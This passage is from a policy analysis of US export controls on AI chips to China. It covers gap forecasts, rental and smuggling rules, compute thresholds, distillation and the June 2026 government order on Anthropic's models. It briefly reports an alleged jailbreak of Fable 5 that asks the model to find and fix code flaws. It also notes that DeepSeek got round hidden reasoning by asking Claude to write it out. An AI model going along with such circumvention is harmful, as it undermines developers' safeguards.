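| CNBC, cited by Tao | The gap could widen through 2027 |
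| scaling01, July 2026 | Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around March 2027 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | The gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years |

Some of these predictions would be weak evidence even if they came true. A nine-month gap is only two months more than the average since 2023 and well within the range of past gaps. Longer intervals between releases would have a similarly modest effect. If a company released a new model every 12 months instead of every six, its best model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last.

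The forecast for Mythos Preview is more useful because scaling01 based it on the trend before the tightening. If no Chinese model has reached that level by mid-June 2027, progress will have been slower than the forecast's 90 percent interval allowed. If one reaches it by March, the new measures have probably had little effect so far. That would still be weak evidence, because much of the training for a model released in early 2027 may have happened before the rule took effect.

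It will also be difficult to tell which measure caused a slowdown. According to one of The Business Times' sources, GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has reportedly started to distil models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*), so it has not completely lost the help it gets from distillation.

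Kimi K4 could provide a more specific test of how much rented chips matter. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would come out around January 2027, six months after K3. KIberblick expects K4 in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute. If Moonshot lost that compute and still released a strong K4 on time, that would suggest it can replace the chips more easily than its own insiders think.

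## When should controls be tightened or loosened if the future need for compute is unknown?

Chip controls are most effective while compute still determines who has the best AI and China can't make enough chips of its own. Both conditions will end, but nobody knows when. If the United States waits for certainty, the controls may have lost much of their effect by the time it acts, but acting early could mean accepting the downsides of restrictions that turn out to be pointless.

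### Why controls lose their effect

Export controls become less effective over time for two reasons. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a rival reaches it sooner with the chips it has. China's own chip output is also growing, though from a level far below what its developers want, so an import ban removes a smaller share of their supply each year.

Suppose Chinese developers have 12 units of compute, two of them from Chinese chips. If they lost the other ten, they would have a sixth of what they had before. If Chinese factories later supply 10 units out of 20, the same ban only halves their compute. With compute growing fourfold a year on both sides, the lag formula gives these setbacks:

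| Share of compute from Chinese chips | Setback with 3× software progress a year | Setback with 10× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sixth | 8.7 months | 5.8 months |
| One half | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |

If both changes happened, the ban would lose almost three quarters of its effect. A drop in compute requirements mainly weakens controls meant to delay a rival or deny it something, but growth in Chinese chip output weakens every kind of control on chip sales.

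### The case for tightening now

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for tightening. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds because developers also need compute to find better algorithms. The side with more compute when AI systems take over the research could therefore gain a lasting lead. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up suggests that AI systems may have begun to take over.

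Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and blocked distillation. To show what is at stake, it cites its own Mythos Preview model, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find those bugs before anyone fixed them.

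A comfortable lead would also give American companies time to test their models, whereas companies in a close race feel pressure to release early. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a related argument in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026): people who think self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits have an extra reason to want strict controls, because the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

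The promised lead is hard to get from compute alone. Anthropic cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened access. If compute grows fourfold and software improves threefold each year, that advantage gives a lead of just under 12 months, even assuming Chinese developers get no help from distillation. With tenfold software progress, the lead is less than eight months. At the slower rate, a 24-month lead would require 144 times China's compute, or American developers would have to keep each new method secret for more than two years. Automated research might make up the difference if Chinese developers couldn't copy its results, but nobody has yet observed that.

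Anthropic also doubts that tighter controls would do much to speed up Chinese chipmaking, since Beijing was already spending heavily on it before 2022. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. David Feith estimates in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still weaker than the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

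Prominent members of both parties in Congress now support tightening controls. According to Hendrix, Tim Scott told the Senate hearing on 3 December that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut".

### The case against tightening

Jensen Huang argued the opposite in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, available as an edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*. His main argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese developers, who he says are half of the world's AI developers, had to start writing software for Chinese chips. If their open models come to run best on Huawei hardware, countries that adopt the models will have a reason to buy the hardware too. The United States would then lose both the Chinese market and its hold over AI infrastructure elsewhere.

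Huang also believes that China already has enough compute for the capabilities Americans worry about. He says that Anthropic trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of compute, and that China's cheap energy lets its companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also argues that most progress in AI comes from better algorithms, and that China has plenty of researchers to find them.

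The claim about capabilities has not held up well so far. Three months after the interview, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at attacking Chrome. Huang also said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips. Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though Huang may have been counting other kinds of chips. Patel pointed out that even if better algorithms matter most, researchers still need compute to find them.

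The argument about dependence is stronger, but Beijing's refusal to let in most of the approved H200s counts against it. The Chinese government evidently wants self-reliance whether or not American chips are available, so selling more of them may give the US little influence over it. Sales may give the US more influence over Chinese companies. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

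It is also unclear how firmly Nvidia's software ties developers to its chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, though that takes a lot of engineering. Apple and Tesla sold their products in China for years, and Chinese companies built successful rivals anyway. Huang responded to that comparison in the interview by saying that computing platforms are much harder to leave than a brand of car.

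Some officials hope to gain influence by selling chips with conditions. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes the approved H200 sales as a hedge that keeps some leverage without cutting China off. It also reports that critics warn American companies could finance the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026). Colette Kress estimated the future Chinese market for AI chips at nearly $50 billion. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that tighter controls would hold back.

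The cost of export controls to the United States depends more on whether Chinese suppliers later use their protected home market to become competitive abroad than on Nvidia's lost sales. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of those that China doesn't buy to someone else. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China. The American Action Forum also counts the cost of complying with the rules and the risk that suppliers in countries with looser rules will take American companies' customers.

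### Had AI progress reached a plateau?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) bases its case for loosening controls on a forecast about AI. Brookings accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at all mental tasks, was a few years away and only American chips could produce it. But in February 2026 it saw signs of a plateau: scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", new models brought only modest gains, and leading models were becoming interchangeable products that differed mainly in price and ease of use. If AI is plateauing, strict controls would give up the world's largest chip market for little benefit.

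Brookings' claim of a plateau was easier to believe when its article came out, after OpenAI had cut back on training compute for GPT-5. But finding a way to improve models with less training compute doesn't mean that improvement is running out. Mythos Preview came out two months after the article, and GPT-6 Astra made large gains on some tests in September. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is also evidence against a plateau. The best evidence for Brookings' view is that GPT-6 barely improved on the Artificial Analysis index, but one index is not enough to support a general plateau.

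Brookings was also wrong to treat leading models as interchangeable, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on a private programming test showed.

This removes the reason Brookings gave for loosening controls in 2026, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Brookings's other points don't depend on a plateau. Controls can still drive customers away from American suppliers, and Zhipu's GLM-5, which Brookings says relied entirely on Chinese chips, is a sign that China has alternatives.

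### Eight possible futures

Brookings drew on a framework in which the decision to tighten or loosen controls depends on three questions. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman set it out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs in January. Sullivan was the national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the controls, and Feldman previously built AI systems for the US government. Their first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", strong in some areas and weak in others. The second is whether followers can copy breakthroughs easily. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using what others invent. With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

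| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman recommend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect models, compute and talent, and use the lead to develop AI more carefully |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Strengthen defences; use chip controls to buy time unless China has good chips of its own |
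| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences, and spread American systems abroad |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Share AI with partners, and keep the critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread AI abroad; controls help less and may do harm |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

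In the four worlds where China is racing, the value of export controls depends at least as much on how easily China can catch up as on whether AI becomes superintelligent. Controls stay valuable in World 5, where AI never becomes superintelligent, but lose much of their value in World 3, where it does. Brookings overlooks this by assuming that superintelligence would be hard to copy. So even if AI had reached a plateau, anyone arguing for looser controls would also need evidence that Chinese developers could keep up without American chips.

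Catching up has so far been somewhere between easy and hard. Chinese developers have usually matched American models within months, but with the help of American chips and distillation. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that US policy partly determines how hard catching up is, since tighter controls make it harder. Their framework is therefore difficult to use as a guide to export controls, because a government can't simply observe the difficulty and then choose its policy.

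They recommend picking the most likely world as a base case, then checking how each policy would do in the worst ones. A government should prefer policies that work in several worlds or that it can reverse, and intelligence agencies should watch for signs that the odds of each world are changing. Sullivan helped design the controls and called Trump's decision to sell the H200 "nuts", so he is not a neutral judge of them. But the framework doesn't favour strict controls in every world.

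### How far apart are the two policies?

Rhodium Group estimated how two opposite policies would change the compute ratio, which compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under the transactional policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it ends that access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

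| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

The difference in 2027 comes mainly from access to American chips. Strict enforcement raises the ratio from 6 to 12 that year, because Chinese factories can't replace so much compute so quickly. By 2030 Chinese output matters much more. Under strict enforcement, fast growth in output cuts the ratio from 17 to 5, because Chinese companies have few other sources of compute. Under the transactional policy, it cuts the ratio only from 5 to 3, because rented American chips make up for part of any shortage.

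We can use these numbers to roughly test Huang's argument. Suppose strict enforcement guaranteed fast growth in Chinese chip output, while the transactional policy guaranteed slow growth. The ratio in 2030 would be 5 under both policies. If the choice of policy affected Chinese output any less, the United States would have a larger advantage under strict enforcement. So on Rhodium's figures, Chinese self-reliance could at most cancel out the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030. It might outweigh that benefit later, because a large Chinese chip industry would keep growing.

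Even the larger differences are only a few months. If compute grows fourfold and software improves threefold each year, strict enforcement would add about two and a half months to China's lag in 2027. In 2030 it would add about six months if Chinese output grows slowly and two and a half if it grows quickly. These estimates use national ratios, and the gap between any two companies may differ.

Whether those months matter depends on how AI research develops. Goujon and Reynolds say the fundamental question is whether fully automated AI research would give the first country to achieve it a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. If full automation could give a decisive lead and may come in the next two years, the ratio in 2027 matters most, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2030 would come too late. If the contest lasts well into the 2030s, Huang's concern matters more.

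The US government has recently moved towards strict enforcement. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to ship such chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Rhodium nevertheless thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. It also considers stopping smuggling and unregulated renting essential under either policy, because the United States can't bargain with access to its chips if Chinese companies can get them without permission.

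### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose that strict export controls bring a benefit B = 10 if compute stays decisive, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise. They cost K = 2 in either case. If the government waits a year, it learns whether compute is decisive, but controls introduced then bring only 0.6B, or 6.

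- Acting now is worth 10p − 2 on average.
- Waiting is worth 4p. With probability p the government learns that compute is decisive, introduces controls and gains 6 − 2 = 4. Otherwise it does nothing and pays nothing.
- Never acting is worth 0.

| Probability that compute stays decisive | Act now | Wait a year | Never act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
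| 80% | 6 | 3.2 | 0 |

Acting now beats never acting if p is above 0.2. It beats waiting only if p is above 1/3, because 10p − 2 is then larger than 4p. Between those values, acting now does more good than harm on average, but the government would do better to wait for the answer.

More generally, if waiting leaves a fraction f of the benefit, acting now beats waiting when

p > K / ((1 − f) × B + K)

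as long as controls would still be worth introducing after the wait.

Allowing chip sales while waiting lowers this threshold, because the government can't take the chips back if it later learns that compute is decisive. Suppose the sales reduce the remaining benefit from 6 to 3. Waiting is then worth only p, so acting now is better if p is above about 0.22.

The case for acting now is weaker if controls push China to build factories and software that it keeps after the controls end. The government can't reverse that if it later learns that compute doesn't matter. Suppose this raises K from 2 to 4. Acting now is then worth 10p − 4 and waiting is worth 2p, so acting now is better only if p is above 0.5.

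| Version of the example | Acting now beats never acting if p is above | Acting now beats waiting if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Irreversible chip sales | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Irreversible self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only a 50% chance of learning the answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |

When both effects apply, controls introduced a year late would have a benefit of 3 and a cost of 4, so waiting is no better than never acting. The last row uses the original costs but assumes we learn less during the year of waiting. This is probably more realistic, because it will be hard to tell which of the late-2026 measures caused any Chinese slowdown.

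The numbers are invented, but they help show where Anthropic and Huang disagree. Anthropic believes that p is high and that waiting would lose most of the benefit, while Huang believes that p is low and that self-reliance would do large and lasting harm. Someone who agrees with Anthropic about compute could still oppose tightening if they agree with Huang about self-reliance.

Both kinds of irreversibility are only partial. Buyers keep their chips, but the chips become less important as the world's supply grows. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a shipment equal to 10 percent of one year's world sales would equal only 0.6 percent of a year's sales three years later. The harm from selling it would therefore come mostly in the first few years, which matters a great deal if AI takes over AI research in those years. Only the Chinese self-reliance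 that American policy causes should count against the controls, and that part may be fairly small because China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls began.

For the next year or two, a p above one third is easy to defend if the aim is to keep a lead or to limit how widely China can deploy AI. The largest training runs are growing again, and researchers and users both need more compute than they can get. The same p is harder to defend if the aim is to deny China a fixed capability until 2030, because software progress of even threefold a year would cut the compute needed for it about 80-fold in four years. A government could therefore reasonably tighten controls now and plan to review them well before 2030. Rented compute suits this plan better than sold chips because a government can withdraw access later.

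### Keeping the option to restrain AI

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* adds a reason to act early that is separate from competition with China. Governments may one day decide that AI has become too dangerous to develop further, and Barnett asks whether they would still be able to stop its development. He considers a plan in which countries ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move their AI chips into monitored data centres and let rivals verify compliance. The plan works only if governments know where the chips are and dangerous models still take a lot of compute to train.

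Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such a plan much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could undo each. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. Six are difficult, such as the spread of chips that nobody can track. The other four, including a country's refusal to allow inspections, are reversible. Acting before anyone trains a dangerous model is especially important, because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a few, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

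Barnett argues that, unlike in the option-value example, the government doesn't know how much it would lose by waiting a year to act on chip controls. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or recognise a model that could automate AI research before someone has built it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early.

By itself, that advice could justify almost any restriction at any time, since the point of no return could always be close. The advice is more convincing for the measures Barnett recommends, most of which would cost little compared with halting AI development. These measures include tracking existing chips, building location checks into new ones, favouring cloud access over sales to small buyers and requiring companies to report what their models can do. If such measures cost 0.2 in the original example instead of 2, acting now would be better than waiting at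 any probability above about 5 percent.

Export controls could help or hurt this plan. Barnett wants stricter enforcement against smuggling, because smuggled chips leave few records, and wants chipmaking equipment to stay in a few countries. But if tighter controls led China to build a complete chip industry, many of the world's new chips would come from factories that the United States and its allies could not monitor without China's agreement. A ban on dangerous training runs would need China's agreement anyway. Barnett suggests that the US and Chinese governments could start by telling each other where their largest AI data centres are.

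## Which controls would keep their value if compute mattered less?

If AI came to need much less compute, controls on the chips that train models would lose value first. A rival could train a dangerous model on chips it already had, and only a shortage of chips to run the model would still limit the rival. Controls on the chips that run models, and on the models themselves, would keep more of their value, although each has weaknesses.

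The table compares eight possible targets for controls in three futures. In the first, extra compute stays decisive. In the second, better methods cut compute needs quickly and reach Chinese developers within months. In the third, a shortage of good data limits progress more than a shortage of chips does. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Target | Legal state in December 2026 | Compute stays decisive | Methods improve and spread quickly | Data becomes scarce |
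| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top training chips | Sales to China need a licence, which applicants for Blackwell chips can expect to be refused | High | Low for denying a capability, high for keeping a lead | Medium |
| Inference chips | Licence needed above set limits; some weaker chips are free to sell | High | High for limiting deployment | High, because models generate much of the new data |
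| Memory and chipmaking equipment | Licence needed for advanced types | High, but slow to work | Medium | Medium |
| Remote access | Licence needed since November for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies | High | Falls as the fixed limit loses its meaning | Medium |
| Model weights | No standing export control | High, because a thief skips the training run | Medium, because a rival can soon train its own | High |
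| Access to models | No standing export control; one order in June, since lifted | Medium | Medium | High |
| Distillation | Legal in itself, but developers' terms restrict it | Medium | Medium | High |
| Research knowledge | Published work is free to share | Medium | High if secrets hold, but here they leak | Low |

### Chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

Inference needs fast memory as well as fast calculation, so a limit on calculation alone can miss chips that are good at inference. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed, low enough to fit under the 2023 limits, but it reads from memory about a fifth faster. When it serves one user at a time, it can generate text at least as quickly as an H100. Serving many users at once takes more calculation, which favours the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a limit on memory bandwidth in January 2026, but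 that limit, 6,500 gigabytes per second, is well above the H20's 4,000 and the H200's 4,800.

Limits on inference chips would keep their value even if models became much cheaper to run, as long as people kept finding more work for the models to do.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on more kinds of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. It also created new foreign direct product rules, which let the United States control some goods made abroad with American technology. Memory is a useful target because training and inference chips both need it. A Chinese factory that can make enough processors but not enough memory still can't make many good AI chips.

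Equipment controls work slowly because the machines already in China keep running, but each machine they block reduces chip output there for years. Software progress doesn't weaken these controls the way it weakens a limit based on a model's training compute, because a factory needs the same machines however efficient AI becomes. The controls still can't stop a rival from reaching a fixed level of capability with chips it has already made.

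### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was barred from buying. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that exemption, mainly by controlling the chips in the data centre, since those are clearly exports.

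An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

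Compute counts as significant when its total processing performance, the score that the January rule also uses, adds up to more than 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell chip about 40,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. Morrison Foerster explains how the rule closes some obvious ways around it:

- Data centres count together if a network lets them share work as a single system.
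- The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive.
- Foreign-made servers are covered however small their American content.

Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on most operators, because most want more American chips. But the rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it seems to leave out data centres in the United States. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it could supply plenty of compute for experiments, many of which need only a few chips.

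The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion to China. The requirement applies even if the exporter knows of no Chinese customer. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This part of the rule is easier to enforce than the data-centre control, but it burdens local companies that have nothing to do with China.

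The third part concerns foundries, the factories that make chips other companies have designed. A Chinese designer could try to get AI chips made abroad by describing them as something else. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry or packaging company could show otherwise. The new rule gives those companies fewer ways to show this when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. This part would keep its value longest if China's own factories stayed behind foreign ones, since it keeps Chinese designers from having their AI chips made abroad instead.

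The US government may still change the details, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule also takes positions on whether past rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those positions "significant but contestable".

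### Why fixed thresholds lose their meaning

Better methods can weaken a control, such as the 12 million limit, even if the rule doesn't change. Chips with that combined score can do 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, they would do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore already train a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in five months. A run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, the earlier estimate for 90 days on the GPT-6 cluster, would take it 84 years. But if software progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year, a model as good as GPT-6 will take 1/81 of the compute after four years, and the company could then train one in about a year. If progress cuts it to a tenth each year, the company would reach that point after two years.

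BIS would have to lower the limit at the same rate to keep it equally strict. The table shows the required limit, with the equivalent number of Blackwell chips in brackets.

| Years from now | Limit with 3× software progress a year | Limit with 10× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12,000,000 (300) | 12,000,000 (300) |
| 1 | 4,000,000 (100) | 1,200,000 (30) |
| 2 | 1,300,000 (33) | 120,000 (3) |
| 3 | 440,000 (11) | 12,000 (less than 1) |
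| 4 | 150,000 (4) | 1,200 (less than 1) |

A standard server with eight Blackwell chips scores 320,000. With threefold progress, the limit would fall below that in a little over three years, and exporters would need to worry about who rented even a single server. With tenfold progress, this would happen in about 19 months, and by the fourth year the limit would fall below the score of an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card from 2023 that scores about 1,900. The present rule counts only chips on the control list, so BIS would have to add gaming cards to the list for the limit to cover them.

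The 2023 limit of 4,800 per chip already caught a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. A much lower limit would mean licensing, or at least tracking, hardware that shops sell by the million to gamers, video editors and university researchers. Officials would spend more of their time on harmless buyers, and smugglers would have far more places to buy from.

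BIS needs to keep lowering the limit only if it wants to deny China a fixed capability. If it wants to preserve a lead, it can leave the limit where it is, because better methods help both sides, or raise it as American chips improve. The January rule's ceiling of 21,000 is about half of a Blackwell chip's score, so if the next generation were twice as fast, a ceiling of 42,000 would preserve the same proportion. The rule also caps shipments at 50 percent of the volume sold to US customers, and that cap adjusts automatically as US sales change.

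### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A government can avoid drifting chip thresholds by controlling a model directly. The United States tried this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was publicly available, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for selected users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

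The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day, including Americans.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest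 AI models*. The government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*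 (Sobhan, 2026). The order's most lasting effect may therefore be on how American companies release models, which has little to do with China.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the power to do this. According to Just Security, the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

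The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", and Tech Policy Press notes that the order seems to extend this idea from technical knowledge to the use of an AI system. But BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a company's servers, without downloading it, is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the order restricted the models and identified no controlled information in their answers. BIS has said that being able to get such information is not a release of it.

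The government would have had a stronger position if it had used a published list of controlled models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a list entry for the weights, or parameters, of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it and the November rule deleted it. The entry's threshold of 10^26 training operations would also have become outdated. If software progress were threefold a year, by December 2026 a developer could have matched a model at the limit with about an eighth as much compute.

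The order had one clear advantage over chip controls. It took effect within hours, because the models ran on servers Anthropic could control. No US order could have done the same to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released with open weights a month later. The order also did little to keep the models from Chinese companies, because Anthropic already refused to sell to them and they had been getting access through fraudulent accounts.

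Weights need stronger protection than access does, because a government can't take back a stolen copy. At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters would fit on a portable drive. Someone who stole a leading model would skip the training run and need only enough chips to run the model. The advantage would last until the thief's own country could train an equally good model, which has usually taken Chinese developers less than a year.

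### Blocking distillation and protecting research

Stopping distillation could set a follower back more than a large increase in the compute ratio would. In the earlier example, if distillation cuts the follower's compute needs to a third, ending it would add about five months to the lag, while doubling the compute ratio would add about three. If data became scarce, stopping distillation would matter even more, because a stronger model's answers are data the follower can't easily produce itself.

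Distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic's February figures, about 16.6 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, average roughly 700 per account. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could send that many, so a simple limit on use would either miss the campaign or annoy paying customers. Developers have to look for signs that accounts are being coordinated, such as similar prompts or thousands of accounts switching to a new model at once. They can also check customers' identities and take action against resellers.

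Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. This makes each exchange less useful for training, though DeepSeek got around it by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Developers could also delay public release of their best models, though they would lose sales.

These measures work much better if all the leading developers adopt them. Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. The joint advisory from US security agencies in September named the companies involved, but it doesn't require anyone to block them. A shared system for reporting suspicious accounts would be a cheap next step, and its value wouldn't depend much on how fast compute needs fell.

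Research knowledge is harder to protect. US export rules don't cover published research, and researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Secrecy is more valuable when methods improve faster, but rivals also have more reason to hire people who know those methods.

Government restrictions on foreign researchers could easily do more harm than good. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models. If such restrictions lasted, some of those researchers would probably leave, and some might go to Chinese companies.

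### Should controls be broad or narrow?

Chatham House, a British think tank, supports broad, layered controls, while the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, supports controls focused narrowly on chipmaking equipment.

The argument for combining several controls is that Chinese developers who couldn't buy the best chips turned to smuggling, renting and distillation, so a control on only one of these would mostly push them toward the others.

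The argument for controlling only chipmaking equipment is that the equipment, which only a few companies make, is the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. If the United States kept the machines out of China but sold chips freely, Chinese factories would stay behind while American companies kept their customers and revenue. Chinese chipmakers would also lose the protected market that Jensen Huang warns about. And officials could track a few hundred large machines more easily than millions of chips.

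We can roughly compare the two approaches using Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030. The comparison assumes that equipment controls decide whether Chinese chip output grows slowly or quickly, though China's own engineering matters too. The extra lag assumes fourfold compute growth and threefold software progress a year.

| Policy | US–China compute ratio in 2030 | Extra Chinese lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
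| Neither control works | 3 | none |
| Equipment controls work, but China can get American compute | 5 | 2.5 months |
| Chip and rental controls work, but Chinese output grows quickly | 5 | 2.5 months |
| Both work | 17 | 8.4 months |

Together the two kinds of control add over three times as much lag as either does alone. An embargo on chips achieves little if Chinese factories can make replacements, and limiting those factories achieves little if Chinese companies can import or rent the chips they need. This is a good argument for at least two layers of control, but not for every possible layer, because each one brings compliance costs, disputes with allies and mistakes like cutting off American users in June.

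Critics argue that compute is a poor proxy for dangerous capability. Grok 4 and o1 are evidence for this, since Grok 4 improved little despite a huge amount of training compute, and o1 improved a lot with only slightly more. General capability scores can also mislead, because two models with similar scores can differ widely in hacking ability.

The criticism is strongest against rules that use a single compute threshold to separate safe models from dangerous ones. It is weaker against limits on a country's total supply of chips, because a country with ten times the compute can run more experiments and more copies of its models even if some of its developers waste their share. Officials can also measure compute before anyone trains a model, but can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards. Judging capability directly did not settle the argument in June either, when Anthropic and the government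 disagreed about whether the same jailbreak mattered.

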